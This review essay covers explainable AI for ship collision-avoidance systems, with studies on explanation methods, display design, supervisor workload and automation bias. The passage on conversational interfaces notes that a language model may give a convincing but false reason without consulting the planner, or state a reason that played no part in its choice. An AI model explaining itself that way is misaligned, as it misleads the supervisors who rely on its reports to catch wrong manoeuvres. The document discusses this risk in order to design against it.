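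| Trial | Traffic | Accepted | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | One other vessel: a head-on encounter and a crossing | 4 in each | 0 |
| 3 | Two vessels, both head-on | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | Two crossing vessels, one to give way to and one to stand on for | 3 | 1 |

The foil has to be a candidate that the planner has already evaluated. In the third trial, three officers declined because they wanted to contact the other ships and agree on a manoeuvre that departed from the COLREGs. Comparing costs could not have settled this, because calling another ship was not among the planner's candidates. The system may also have nothing to compare if an officer wants to turn by 20 degrees, or to turn and come back after ten minutes.

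In the same trial, one officer considered the alternatives especially valuable, and they made the plan easier to accept. Experienced people can evidently read the same explanation and decide differently. The study doesn't show who was right, because it did not define a correct answer or measure performance.

On a scale from 0 to 10, the officers gave generally favourable ratings to usefulness, their understanding of the system's reasoning and having an alternative to compare. They were less certain that the display gave them enough information to decide. It had no camera picture and lacked the usual details from radar plotting and electronic charts. Answers about speed were mixed. The ratings suggested more work for the supervisor, though one officer thought explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved.

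The researchers had chosen which alternative to show, but three of the four officers wanted to choose it themselves, and one of these suggested that the system could offer a first option. One officer thought alternatives with reduced speed were unnecessary because ships rarely slow down to avoid each other. Others asked for alternatives with a different CPA or TCPA. In the crossing encounter, such a request might be "show me the smallest starboard turn that gives 2 miles", which navigators would probably find more natural than a request for the optimal port turn.

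These are four people's reactions to a prototype. The study did not compare the display with and without explanations, and Jose and colleagues warn that novelty may have raised the ratings. The simulated ship was an 8-metre boat capable of 34 knots, which can recover quickly from a poor decision. One officer expected comparing alternatives to be more useful on large ships, because they respond slowly and an early choice commits them for longer.

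### Planners that learn from experience

The method above works because the planner calculates a list of costs that people can read. Some newer planners, such as those trained by reinforcement learning, have no such list. During training, the software practises in a simulator, receives rewards or penalties for the results, and gradually adjusts a neural network to collect more reward. The trained network turns the positions and speeds of the surrounding ships directly into a rudder angle. That angle depends on many thousands of numbers in the network, none of which stands for "Rule 15" or "CPA".

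In *Explainable AI for Ship Collision Avoidance*, Yoshioka and Hashimoto (2024) tried to build some of the missing structure into the network. They trained it in traffic with up to six other ships. Every five seconds it chose a rudder angle of up to 5 degrees to either side. They rewarded it for heading towards a waypoint and penalised it when another ship entered an area around its own ship. This area extended farthest ahead, and farther to starboard than to port.

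The training used two networks. One, the actor, steers. The other, the critic, estimates how much future reward each action will bring, a figure called the Q-value. An ordinary critic produces one Q-value for everything together. Yoshioka and Hashimoto split theirs into one part for the waypoint and one for each other ship:

Q = Q_waypoint + Q_ship 1 + Q_ship 2 + …

A low value for a ship means the critic predicts a dangerous encounter with it. The display can colour each ship by its value, so the supervisor sees which ones the system rates as dangerous.

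Danger alone doesn't explain a turn, because the system may be turning for only one of several dangerous ships. Yoshioka and Hashimoto therefore tried two ways of reading what they call its intention. One subtracts the Q-value of going straight from the Q-value of the chosen rudder angle:

priority = Q(chosen action) − Q(straight ahead)

This is a contrastive explanation that always compares the chosen action with "no rudder". In one simulated run, own ship turned right at 600 seconds, and the priority for avoiding collisions rose. At 750 seconds it turned left, the priority for the waypoint rose, and the priority for avoiding collisions fell. The system was accepting slightly more danger to return to its route.

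The other reading uses attention, weights that the actor learns for combining information about the other ships. The weights always add up to 1, so some ship has to receive attention even when none is dangerous. In the same run, a harmless overtaking ship received almost all the attention after own ship had avoided every collision. Yoshioka and Hashimoto corrected for this by multiplying each ship's attention by its danger value.

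From either reading, a supervisor could tell fairly directly which ship the vessel is turning for. Neither links the turn to a rule, because the rewards have no term for the COLREGs. "Why not turn to port?" is also harder to answer. The split critic could compare port rudder with starboard rudder for each ship, but only as a rudder order for the next five seconds, while the supervisor is asking about a manoeuvre that lasts 20 minutes.

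### Whether the explanation matches the computation

Yoshioka and Hashimoto acknowledge that a reading based on Q-values is "not guaranteed" to match what the system intends. In their comparison, the two readings agreed at about 600 seconds but followed different trends between 200 and 500 seconds. This matters in practice because supervisors shown different readings would have received different accounts of the same ship behaviour.

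Part of the difficulty is that the danger values come from the critic, which trained the actor but does not steer the ship. The attention values do come from the actor, but they show only how much each ship influenced its decision relative to the others, not whether that influence was towards left or right rudder.

The definition of intention also changed after the preprint. A poster by Yoshioka multiplies attention by the difference between the Q-value of the chosen action and the lowest Q-value of any action, so the foil is now the worst action available to the ship. A Japanese press release from Osaka Metropolitan University describes this as attention multiplied by the change in danger caused by the chosen action. A vessel passing safely to port could then score highly because turning towards it would be dangerous, even if own ship was turning to avoid another vessel.

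No seafarers took part in the 2024 evaluation, and the poster lists having them assess the intentions as future work. The headline of Osaka Metropolitan University's *Explainable AI for ship navigation raises trust, decreases human error* (2025) is therefore stronger than the evidence supports. In the text, Hashimoto says only that the researchers think they can earn the trust of maritime workers.

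#### A readable copy of the network

Another approach leaves the network unchanged and trains a simpler model, called a surrogate, to imitate it. Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2022) did this in *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* for a simulated vessel that docks itself in Trondheim harbour. The network took nine inputs describing the vessel and its surroundings and controlled three thrusters.

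Their surrogate, a linear model tree, asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the berth is closer than a certain distance. Each path through the questions ends in a leaf, which contains a simple formula for the thruster commands. The formula multiplies each input x by a weight w, so the share of input i in the result is

importance of i = wᵢxᵢ / Σ |wⱼxⱼ|

The first tree had 681 leaves. On average, its commands differed from the network's by about 8 to 9 per cent of each thruster's range. When it steered the vessel itself, it hit an obstacle about 3 percentage points more often than the network did. The two differed most in situations where the network also failed, so the tree's explanations were least accurate when an operator would most need them. Gjærum and colleagues suggested that a large disagreement could be used to alert the person in charge.

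*Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* (Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues, 2022) describes a later version of the tree that splits first on the vessel's position, then on obstacles and then on speed. With 312 leaves, the average error fell to about 1 to 2 per cent. Small errors can still build up, and from some difficult starting positions, vessels steered by the trees hit the harbour limits, although the network had docked safely from the same positions.

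Gjærum and colleagues also drew separate displays for developers and operators. The operator's version groups eight of the inputs under four headings: distance to the berth, speed, obstacles and heading. This is much faster to read than dozens of curves, but they point out that an operator could take a long bar for speed to mean that the vessel is going fast, when it means that speed influenced the command. They had not yet tested either display with users.

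The importance figures do not fully explain even the tree's own output, because they use only the formula in the leaf and ignore the tests that led to it. If being 50 metres from the quay puts the vessel in a leaf for slow manoeuvring, that distance may determine the output and still not count in the figures. Some leaves contain only a constant, so they offer no explanation.

Zou and Borst (2025), in *Algorithmic transparency in path planning*, report a more basic objection from other researchers, that explanations from a simplified copy are only observations of how a system behaves, because the copy is not based on how the system works. Two models can both command a turn to starboard, one because of a ship and the other because of the next waypoint, and comparing their commands would not reveal the difference. A display could at least run the copy alongside the network and withhold the copy's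 explanation whenever their commands disagree. That would remove the explanations that are clearly wrong, but it would not show that the rest are correct.

The objection applies less to Jose's method. It also produces explanations after the planner has finished, but it draws them from the costs that decided the planner's choice, not from a second model. Its messages can still be selective, as the crossing encounter shows.

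The gap disappears if the readable model does the steering. Gjærum and colleagues note that a sufficiently accurate tree could replace the network, and its importance figures would then describe the real controller, but their trees were not good enough. In *Development of Explainable Ai Models Through Behavior Tree Transformation*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues convert a learned avoidance policy into a decision tree and then into a behaviour tree, a chart of conditions and actions that experts can read and edit. The edited tree can also retrain the original network. In their simulations, the conversion preserved performance. For supervision, it matters whether the tree or the retrained network steers, because if the network does, the tree is again only a description of it.

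For now, a planner with explicit costs is easier to supervise than a learned one. A designer who wants the flexibility of a learned planner could let it suggest manoeuvres and use an explicit cost function to check them. The supervisor would then see why a manoeuvre passed the check, but not why the learned planner suggested it.

### Drawing the search itself

Zou and Borst try to make a separate explanation unnecessary by showing how the planner searches. Many route-finding programs build a search tree, which branches out from the start until one branch reaches the goal. Zou and Borst extracted these trees from more than ten such programs and drew them on a web page at six levels of detail.

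They then tested the drawings on 40 people with no expertise in path planning. More detail generally helped participants understand the program correctly and feel confident about it, but some levels of detail confused them, especially when the program behaved unexpectedly. Programs that try out random points seemed easier to follow than those that work through a fixed graph.

These results concern understanding how a program works, but a supervisor judging one plan may not need to know how the program searched for it. Zou and Borst expect that understanding the process will lead naturally to understanding the result, but someone can follow every step of a search and still miss that a fishing boat is absent from its map. Their method seems better suited to training, where a supervisor can learn how the planner tends to behave without time pressure.

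Extracting data about the search can also slow a program down considerably. Zou and Borst recommend storing only the necessary data while the program runs and preparing the drawing afterwards. The search in Johansen's planner would be easier to draw, because the planner evaluates every candidate in full anyway. The display could show a fan of 52 tracks, coloured by cost. In the crossing encounter, the supervisor could see whether the starboard turn was only slightly better than the alternatives or was the only reasonable choice. If two opposite turns have nearly equal costs, a small change in the traffic may reverse the plan.

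Zou and Borst also describe a method by Brandão and colleagues for answering a person who asks why the planner did not take another path. The software finds the smallest change to the map that would have made that path the best one. For a ship, the change could be to the traffic or the rules instead. In the example, the port turn would be the best choice if the encounter were not a crossing in which own ship gives way. The supervisor then knows which assumption to check, information that the original message leaves out.

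### Asking the system a question

The designers of a fixed display can't anticipate every alternative a supervisor might consider. Jose and colleagues suggest that a conversational interface, which takes questions in ordinary language, could let supervisors examine possible manoeuvres in more depth.

Researchers have tried natural-language interfaces on other marine vehicles for some years. Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues (2018), in *Keep Me in the Loop*, combined one with a graphical display to improve operators' situation awareness. In the trials described in *A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications* (2018), people in an onshore control centre used one to monitor an underwater vehicle on a survey. *Exploring interaction with remote autonomous systems* examined how twelve marine scientists and engineers used a prototype and what content and style suited them.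 An underwater survey rarely requires an answer within a minute or two, so this experience applies only partly to collision avoidance.

Hodne, Skåden and colleagues, in *Conversational user interfaces for maritime autonomous surface ships*, propose an interface that would let people outside the ROC, on other ships and at shore stations, ask an autonomous ship about its status, decisions and intentions. This would relieve the ship's operator of some radio traffic. The officers who declined the plan in Jose's third trial wanted this kind of contact. But according to Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, the participants in Hodne's simulator study trusted the interface less than they would a human officer. Hodne's team concluded that the interface needed closer links to the ship's autonomous system and continued oversight from the ROC.

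Those links matter because a language model can produce a convincing answer without consulting the planner. If the supervisor asks "Why not turn to port?", the model might reply that the port turn would pass too close to the target, which is false because the port turn has the larger CPA. A safer design would use the language model only to interpret the question and phrase the reply. The planner would evaluate the port turn, and the reply would give the turn's CPA, the rule and the distance ahead. If the planner has no port turn among its candidates, the interface should tell the supervisor.

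Some reasons for a manoeuvre are not in the planner. Christensen and colleagues use a vision-language model, which interprets both images and text, for hazards whose meaning matters more than their position, such as a flag that can mean divers are in the water. When an unusual scene triggers an alert, the model uses the camera image to choose a cautious manoeuvre from a set of tracks that the software has already checked for open water, or keeps the vessel in place. It gives a brief reason, and the operator can override it at any time.

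In tests on 40 harbour scenes, the model's choices matched people's judgements better than simple geometric rules did. The supervisor can also easily check a reason such as "divers in the water" against the camera picture, by confirming that there is a dive flag and that the manoeuvre leads away from it. This check does not prove that the reason determined the choice, because a model can write a plausible reason that played no part in its decision.

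Spoken answers leave the supervisor's eyes free for the traffic, but they compete with the radio and can't be reread. Written answers stay on the screen, where the supervisor can compare them with the tracks. For a question about a manoeuvre, the most useful answer may be a short sentence and a new track on the chart, since "crosses 2.2 miles ahead" is quicker to judge when the supervisor can see both ships.

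## Deciding how much to show and when

A screen showing everything described so far would include a track with time marks, a circle and a duty label for each target, tables of inputs, the tracks of rejected manoeuvres and a box for typing questions. Each item helps with some judgement, but a supervisor who opens the display with only a minute available cannot use them all. The designer therefore has to choose which stay on the screen and which appear only when needed.

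### Clutter, workload and time

Extra information can make the supervisor's job harder in three ways, which don't always occur together. It can add visual clutter, where some marks make others harder to find. It can increase mental workload, which *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* defines as the portion of a person's mental capacity that a task requires. It can also increase time to comprehend, which is how long someone takes to understand what the system is doing and what it will do next.

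Dozens of detection circles in a harbour approach clutter the screen but take little time to read. A two-line comparison of a starboard turn with a port turn adds little clutter but takes several seconds to read. Four candidate tracks with nearly equal costs need few marks and no text, but choosing among them takes thought. These problems need different remedies. Thinner lines reduce clutter but don't make a long sentence quicker to read, and an earlier alert doesn't make it easier for a supervisor to find one label among thirty.

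Information can also reduce workload. According to *Robot Transparency and Anthropomorphic Attribute Effects on Human–Robot Interactions*, people have less to guess when a robot gives the cause of an abnormal condition on the road, but very long descriptions and complicated animations add to their workload. A message such as "Slowing: fishing vessel ahead" would likewise save a supervisor from guessing, although the officers who tried Jose's display expected explanations to add work overall.

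People tend to perform best at moderate workloads and make more errors when they are bored or overloaded. On an ocean passage where the CAS runs for hours without intervention, boredom is the more likely problem, and an almost empty screen would not relieve it.

### Thirty-four navigators and sixteen traffic situations

Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) report the most relevant experiment in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance*. They asked 34 navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The experiment used 16 traffic situations at two levels of complexity, and four levels of transparency, which differed in how much the displays revealed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs.

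More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness (SA) without increasing their mental workload. However, they took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when the display also showed its reasoning. Complex traffic made SA, workload and comprehension time worse at every level of transparency, except that transparency cancelled out the effect of complexity on level 2 SA.

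That exception matters for collision avoidance because level 2 (understanding) includes knowing which vessel has to keep clear of which. The reasoning layer shows these relationships, each of which a navigator in busy traffic would otherwise have to work out. But the improvement was in understanding the system's reasoning, which the fuller displays showed directly, so some of the gain may come from reading the answer off the screen. A supervisor who knows that the CAS has labelled an encounter "crossing" still has to decide whether the label is right.

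Comprehension may have taken longer because the reasoning made the planned action harder to find. Alternatively, navigators may have found the action just as quickly and then spent time thinking about the reasons, which is what a designer would want. Removing the reasoning to save time would fix a clutter problem in the first case but discourage checking in the second.

People needed longer but did not report a higher workload, possibly because they could keep the effort comfortable by slowing down. With a countdown they could not slow down, so they might have a higher workload or leave the system's reasons unread. Van de Merwe and colleagues warn developers to take care when applying these principles to time-critical work.

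#### From prepared situations to a live watch

A supervisor who answers an alert has to use the screen to make sense of an encounter they have not been following. Interpreting a prepared situation is quite similar, so the experiment is good evidence that trained navigators can read such layers and learn something from them.

The experiment is weaker evidence about the rest of the watch, because participants know that each situation deserves their attention, whereas a supervisor may already have seen forty routine plans that day. Interpreting a display is also a smaller task than approving a manoeuvre, vetoing it or taking over, and participants don't have other ships to supervise at the same time. If the plan changes while a supervisor is reading it, they have to reread part of it.

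Practice could change the results. Supervisors who use the same layers every day might learn to take in the reasoning at a glance, or they might stop looking at it.

### Why other experiments give different answers

The same group had earlier reviewed the evidence from other fields in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022). They narrowed 1,714 search results to 17 experiments, about half of them military and none of them maritime. Only two found that transparency increased workload. In one, people looked at the display for longer at a time. In the other, they rated the task as more physically demanding, which its researchers put down to having more text to read.

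The review's findings on response time are less clear. Where people had to accept or reject a system's proposals, one experiment found slower responses with more transparency, two found faster ones and one found no difference. Where people supervised automation and stepped in when needed, more transparency tended to come with better SA, lower workload and better performance. Twelve of the 17 experiments used students or other non-experts, so it is doubtful how well the results apply to master mariners.

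Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, reviewed five studies for Australia's defence research organisation. None of the three that measured workload found that transparency affected it. One of the three that measured response time did find an effect. People guiding a team of soldiers along a route spent longer at each checkpoint when the display gave reasons, but adding predictions did not slow them further. This fits the result from the 34 navigators, who also slowed down when shown reasoning.

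Only one of Bhaskara's five studies measured SA. In that study, showing predicted outcomes improved people's understanding and their ability to look ahead, but when the display also showed uncertainty, their scores were no longer reliably better than with the simpler displays. This is a reason for a CAS to show uncertainty only where it could change a judgement, such as when an encounter angle is close to the overtaking limit. Both reviews include experiments with the Army's robotic mule, so their agreement on workload is weaker evidence than it seems.

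*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, together with narrative reviews, as evidence that greater transparency can accompany more accurate use of automation without increasing decision time or perceived workload. The meta-analysis's average result is encouraging, but it can hide particular displays that slow people down.

One display for train drivers did raise workload. In a simulator based on a metro line in Chengdu, 32 young railway professionals each made three drives of about half an hour. The simplest display continuously showed what the train was doing or what the driver had to do. A fuller one added reasons, and the fullest also included predictions, such as how many seconds an automatic deceleration would last.

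With the fullest display, the drivers were better at answering questions about what would happen next but worse at answering questions about the current situation. They also reported more mental demand and effort, and looked at the display for longer. They braked faster on the system's command, but the comparison was not quite even because the fullest display had warned them in advance and the researchers timed them from the command. When an obstacle appeared on the track without any warning from the system, the display made no clear difference to reaction times. Most drivers preferred the middle version.

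#### Whether the information saves a calculation

Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what work the extra information saves the operator. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of six experiments by the same University of Western Australia group, in which students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for a mission. The fuller display showed which vehicle the software rated better on speed, fuel and risk of discovery, and how it had adjusted each score for conditions such as rain. Without this information, the students had to compare the figures themselves. On average, they made correct decisions faster and reported lower workload with the fuller display.

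In van de Merwe's ship displays, by contrast, even the simplest version shows the decision and the planned action. A navigator who only wants to know what the ship will do therefore gains nothing from versions that add the reasons, and has more to look at.

A designer can test each item by asking what work it saves the supervisor. Showing the CPA after the planned turn saves a trial manoeuvre, and showing the target's angle from its own bow saves some error-prone arithmetic. When a target is plainly crossing from starboard, the label "crossing from starboard" saves no work if the system is right. The label is useful only for showing that the system has classified the encounter correctly, and a short code does that as well as a sentence.

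#### Where the information is, and what else needs watching

Where the information appears also matters. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) covers three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson in a full nuclear plant simulator. In the first two, licensed operators saw the automation's activity next to the pumps and valves it controlled. They also had some separate displays and, in one experiment, spoken messages. They responded faster and reported less effort. In the third, software ran the whole plant and its activity appeared on dedicated screens. The operators' workload and situation awareness stayed the same, but they became worse at detecting deviations in the plant.

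Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the separate screens drew attention away and that the operators had trouble monitoring the plant and the software together. The third experiment also used a different kind of automation, so it does not prove that the screens caused the result. It still supports drawing a ship's plan and labels on the radar picture, because a separate "AI window" would give the supervisor something to watch instead of the traffic.

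The train drivers faced a similar conflict because they had to drive, watch the track and read text that kept changing. Experiments in which navigators only interpret a display can easily miss this problem, because the navigators have no other task to neglect. Results also depend on how SA is measured. In one experiment in the 2022 review, the same transparency improved SA on one standard measure but not on another.

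### Fixed layers and layers on request

The simplest arrangement keeps the same layers on the screen all the time. Supervisors learn where everything is and can notice when something is missing, which they cannot do if it may have been switched off. But one setting then has to serve both an empty ocean and the approach to a harbour.

Showing layers of explanation only on request keeps the screen clear and lets the supervisor decide what to read. Vered, Howe and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents*, using a simulation of several vehicles. Some people could ask for parts of the software's explanation, while others had to step through all of it in a fixed order. Those who could choose trusted the system more and performed at least as well. Tatasciore and colleagues report that this group also decided faster and asked for the information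 in 68 per cent of trials.

This is a good argument against making a supervisor click through five screens before approving a turn. It does not show that hiding information works better than displaying it, because nobody in the comparison had all the information on display at once.

Tatasciore and colleagues compared fixed displays with a choice of display in two experiments, with 73 and 88 students. In one part of each experiment, the students could choose between a basic and a fuller display for every mission. The fuller display appeared immediately and added little clutter, yet they chose it for only 41 per cent of missions on average. Twelve students in the first experiment and 21 in the second never opened it. Students' decisions were no more accurate when they had the choice than when they used either fixed display.

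The students sensibly chose the fuller display more often for missions they expected to be difficult, but they did not choose it reliably more often when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. Supervisors could likewise open the reasoning when traffic looks complicated but leave it closed when a simple-looking encounter involves a passenger ferry.

A supervisor also has to suspect a problem before requesting information about it, and would have no reason to suspect that the system had missed a fishing boat. The display should therefore always show anything that could reveal an unsuspected error. It can leave information to be requested when that information answers a question the supervisor already has, such as why the ship is not turning to port.

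### Displays that change by themselves

A display could also add layers when traffic becomes complex or an alert sounds. The level 2 SA result supports this, because reasoning helped navigators understand complex situations. But complexity and reasoning each made navigators take longer to understand the situation, so the extra layers have to appear while there is still time to read them, not when the countdown starts.

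The trigger has a less obvious weakness if it relies on the CAS's own list of targets. If the system misses the fishing boat, it counts one vessel fewer and may rate the traffic as simple. It would then hide the detection marks, which could have shown the operator that a vessel was missing. Always showing the marks would avoid this problem. So would a trigger based on the number of raw radar echoes, although echoes from waves and rain would also set it off.

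Frequent switching may also stop people from getting used to a display. In the fixed part of Tatasciore's first experiment, basic and fuller displays alternated at random, and the fuller one did not help people tell good advice from bad. In the second experiment, each display had its own block of missions, and the fuller one improved speed and accuracy among students who used it last, after plenty of practice, but not among those who used it first. The researchers also changed other things between the experiments, so switching is only one possible explanation for the difference. That possibility is still a reason to let extra items appear in reserved places instead of rearranging the screen.

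Triggers work best when they depend on events that the supervisor can recognise. One is the change from remote supervision to remote control, the two shore-based modes covered in *Explainable AI for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)*, a review of 100 studies (Zhang and Xu, 2025). When the supervisor takes over, the screen can prioritise the traffic and the ship's handling and hide the rejected alternatives.

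Other displays would adapt to the operator. Researchers at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory see a case for automation that adjusts to the operator's state, because fixed systems and those that pilots must activate themselves risk misuse, disuse or over-reliance. *Understanding automation transparency and its adaptive design implications in safety–critical systems* (Saghafian, Vatn and colleagues, 2025) connects adaptive design with transparency. In an ROC, software might estimate a supervisor's workload from eye movements and simplify the screen when the workload seemed too high.

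The signals are hard to interpret. A supervisor who stares at a target for a long time may be overloaded, or may have noticed something wrong with it. If the software assumes overload and removes the reasoning layer, a supervisor who has noticed a problem loses the information they were using to check the plan. Two supervisors discussing the same ship by telephone could also be looking at different screens without realising it. An investigator would need a record of what each of them saw.

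Adapting the display to known facts would be safer than guessing at the supervisor's state of mind. The system has a record of how many ships a supervisor is responsible for and when that person last opened each one. When a supervisor returns to a ship after 40 minutes, the display could briefly mark what has changed: "New target from starboard. Visibility down from 8 miles to 2." This would help the supervisor catch up.

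Overall, the evidence favours a stable base display with a few additions. The following division is a reasonable starting point, though nobody has tested it as a whole.

| When it appears | What to show |
|---|---|
| Always | Planned track with time marks; next course and speed; CPA after the manoeuvre; detection marks; duty label on each relevant target; time left to object |
| When a set condition applies | Encounter angle and its limit, if the two are close; disagreement between sensors; reason for a changed plan; note on conflicting duties |
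| On request | Comparison with a named alternative; fast-forward simulation; table of factors for safe speed; answers to typed questions |

### One alert and 60 seconds

A time budget shows whether a supervisor could use a proposed display before the ship acts. Suppose the supervisor is busy with another vessel when the CAS in the crossing encounter announces that it will turn to 030 degrees in 60 seconds. The times below are illustrative assumptions, and a designer should replace them with measurements from trials.

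| Step | Plan and labels (seconds) | Plus written comparison (seconds) | Plus comparison and simulation (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the alert and open the ship's display | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Find own ship, the targets and any land | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Read the planned action and track | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Check marks and labels against radar or camera | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Read why the CAS rejected the port turn | – | 12 | 12 |
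| Watch 24 minutes of traffic at 60 times normal speed | – | – | 24 |
| Decide and respond | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| **Total** | **50** | **62** | **86** |

With only the plan and labels, the supervisor finishes ten seconds before the deadline. The written comparison adds about 12 seconds, which takes the total just past it. Reading the comparison's roughly 22 words takes nearly seven seconds at 200 words a minute, and finding both turns on the chart takes another five. There is no time for the simulation.

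Ten seconds is a thin margin because response times vary between people and encounters. If the total averages 50 seconds, with a standard deviation of 10, and is normally distributed, about one response in six will come too late. The designer should therefore plan for a slow response in difficult traffic rather than an average one. Tatasciore and colleagues also cite earlier work in which transparency did not offset the harm done by high time pressure, so designers cannot rely on a better display to make up for a short countdown.

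The easiest improvement is often an earlier alert. The ships in this encounter are 22 minutes from their CPA, and the traffic does not require the CAS to give only 60 seconds' notice. If the CAS announced the turn three minutes ahead, the supervisor could read the comparison, watch the simulation and still have more than a minute and a half left. But early plans change more often, so some of that reading would be wasted.

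Sometimes the supervisor really does have only a minute, as when a target that should have stood on suddenly turns towards own ship. Chen and colleagues suggested that in urgent situations people may need only the proposed action and its predicted outcome, but Bhaskara points out that nobody had tested this. In the table, those two items take only eight seconds to read. Shortening the 15-second check would be better than skipping it, because without it the supervisor is only confirming that the plan would work if the system's picture were correct. For instance, the camera view could open already pointed along the new course.

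### Two alerts at once

Now suppose that two ships raise alerts in the same second, each with 60 seconds to go. The supervisor takes 8 seconds to compare them and choose one, and then 50 seconds for each ship:

8 + 50 + 50 = 108 seconds

The supervisor answers for the first ship after 58 seconds, just in time, but answers for the second 48 seconds after it has started to turn. Vetoing the manoeuvre at that point would make the ship turn back, which would confuse the other vessel's crew.

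Dividing the time equally between the two ships is worse. The supervisor would have 26 seconds for each ship but needs 28 just to open the display, find the traffic and read the plan, and so would have to approve or reject both plans without checking them.

*A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* describes a similar problem in hospitals. Central monitors often show dozens of readings for several patients at once, and an emergency nearby can occupy the staff so completely that nobody watches the rest of the unit. In an ROC, the second ship can go unwatched in the same way while the operator deals with the first. Simplifying each ship's display will not solve this, because even the shortest version takes 50 seconds.

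A colleague could take the second alert. If the supervisor hands it over right after the 8-second comparison, the colleague also finishes after 58 seconds. This works only if the colleague is free, the transfer is instant and the new screen opens on the right ship.

Alternatively, the system could stagger the deadlines. If the second ship were in the same crossing encounter, waiting another 48 seconds would reduce its CPA after the turn by about 0.06 nautical miles (110 metres) out of 1.4. A proper check is worth that small reduction, but waiting would not be worthwhile where the ships are much closer together. The CAS therefore has to calculate how much waiting would reduce the CPA in each encounter before it offers the extra time.

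If neither is possible, the supervisor has to choose which plan to leave unchecked, and two identical red symbols don't help with that choice. One line per ship would be enough: "Ship A: crossing, clear label, turns in 60 s. Ship B: crossing, 2.5° from overtaking limit, turns in 60 s." The supervisor should check ship B first because its label is more likely to be wrong. Under a veto arrangement, ship A then turns as planned, and the record should mark its manoeuvre as "not reviewed" instead of "accepted".

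Such clashes need not be rare. Suppose one person supervises six ships in coastal waters, and each raises one alert an hour at random times. During the 50 seconds spent on one alert, the chance that another ship raises one is

1 − e^(−5 × 50 / 3,600) = 6.7 per cent

With 48 alerts in an eight-hour watch, that happens about three times. On the open ocean, with one alert per ship every four hours, it would happen about once in five watches. Both figures assume the ships' alerts are independent, but six ships that enter the same fog bank or fishing ground will tend to need their supervisor at the same time.

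## Whether the display helps operators catch a wrong manoeuvre

A supervisor with enough time can read and understand the whole display and still approve a bad plan. In the crossing encounter, everything on the screen about the turn to 030 degrees can be correct while the ship turns towards a fishing boat that the CAS has missed.

A display can improve operators' understanding without making them better at stopping a wrong manoeuvre. The experiment with 34 navigators in *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* measured situation awareness, workload and how long they took to understand the system. To test whether a display helps operators stop wrong manoeuvres, researchers have to make the system wrong some of the time and count how often operators step in.

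Simulator runs set on a Norwegian fjord gave an early hint that understanding the system and intervening well are separate abilities. Seven navigators each supervised eight encounters, and one intervened in seven of them while another intervened in only two. Navigators who felt they understood the system's reasoning were not clearly better at matching experts' judgements about when intervention was necessary.

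### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine proposes, and it can lead operators to ignore the raw data altogether (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023, *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*). Complacency is a failure to keep watch, as when an overloaded operator attends to one task and wrongly trusts imperfect automation with another (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017, *Agent Reasoning Transparency*).

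A supervisor shows automation bias by approving the turn to 030 degrees without checking the radar, and complacency by never opening the ship's display because the CAS has been right all week. The difference matters to designers because better labels can't help someone who isn't looking at them. The two are hard to separate in experiments, and Wright and colleagues measured complacency by counting how often people accepted wrong advice. They list inexperience, high workload and consistently reliable automation among the causes of complacency. The last is hard to avoid in shipping, because nobody will let a CAS steer until it is consistently reliable.

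A clear display could reduce both problems by making errors visible. If the label "engaged in fishing" appears beside a camera picture of a ferry, the supervisor can see the mistake and has a reason to object. A route line alone would not show it. Having something to check may also keep the supervisor involved.

The display could equally make a wrong manoeuvre harder to catch. A plan shown with a rule number, a closest point of approach (CPA) and a tidy comparison looks as though someone has already checked it. But the software fills in the same sentence template even when its target list is incomplete, so the explanation reads just as smoothly when the plan is wrong. Reading it also takes time the supervisor could spend on the radar.

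Average scores can hide this harm. In the meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, transparency also made people more dependent on the automation, according to Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*. When most advice is right, agreeing more often raises accuracy by itself. Suppose a CAS proposes 1,000 manoeuvres, of which 50 are bad, and a new display makes supervisors readier to accept good and bad ones alike:

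| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Good manoeuvres accepted (of 950) | 760 | 855 |
| Bad manoeuvres rejected (of 50) | 25 | 20 |
| Correct decisions (of 1,000) | 785 | 875 |

Accuracy rises from 78.5 to 87.5 per cent even though five more bad manoeuvres go ahead. How often people accept wrong advice is therefore the figure to look for in collision avoidance. How often they reject sound advice also matters, because a needless intervention can confuse the other ship's crew.

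### Layers that navigators liked

Madsen and colleagues had shown seven students only a route line, and the students had asked for much more. In a later study, they developed transparency layers made up of labels, diagrams and simulations. They followed a human-centred design process, which *Human Centred Design in Autonomous Collision Avoidance* (Madsen, 2024) describes as a cycle in which designers study how people will use the product, specify what users require, produce a design and evaluate it, then repeat the steps until the design meets the requirements.

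Nautical students and licensed navigators tried the layers in a ship simulator. To measure their situation awareness, the researchers froze the scenario and asked them questions about it. In the crossing encounter, a question might be which ship has to give way or how far apart the two will pass.

Participants preferred the layers that improved level 3 situation awareness, the ability to look ahead. But the layers did not improve situation awareness at every level, and the researchers observed a tendency towards passive decision-making. Madsen's summary lists "better performance with transparency layers" near the phrase "refrain from intervention when necessary". If the second phrase means that participants held back when they should have stepped in, as the passive tendency suggests, then some participants let the system go ahead with wrong plans.

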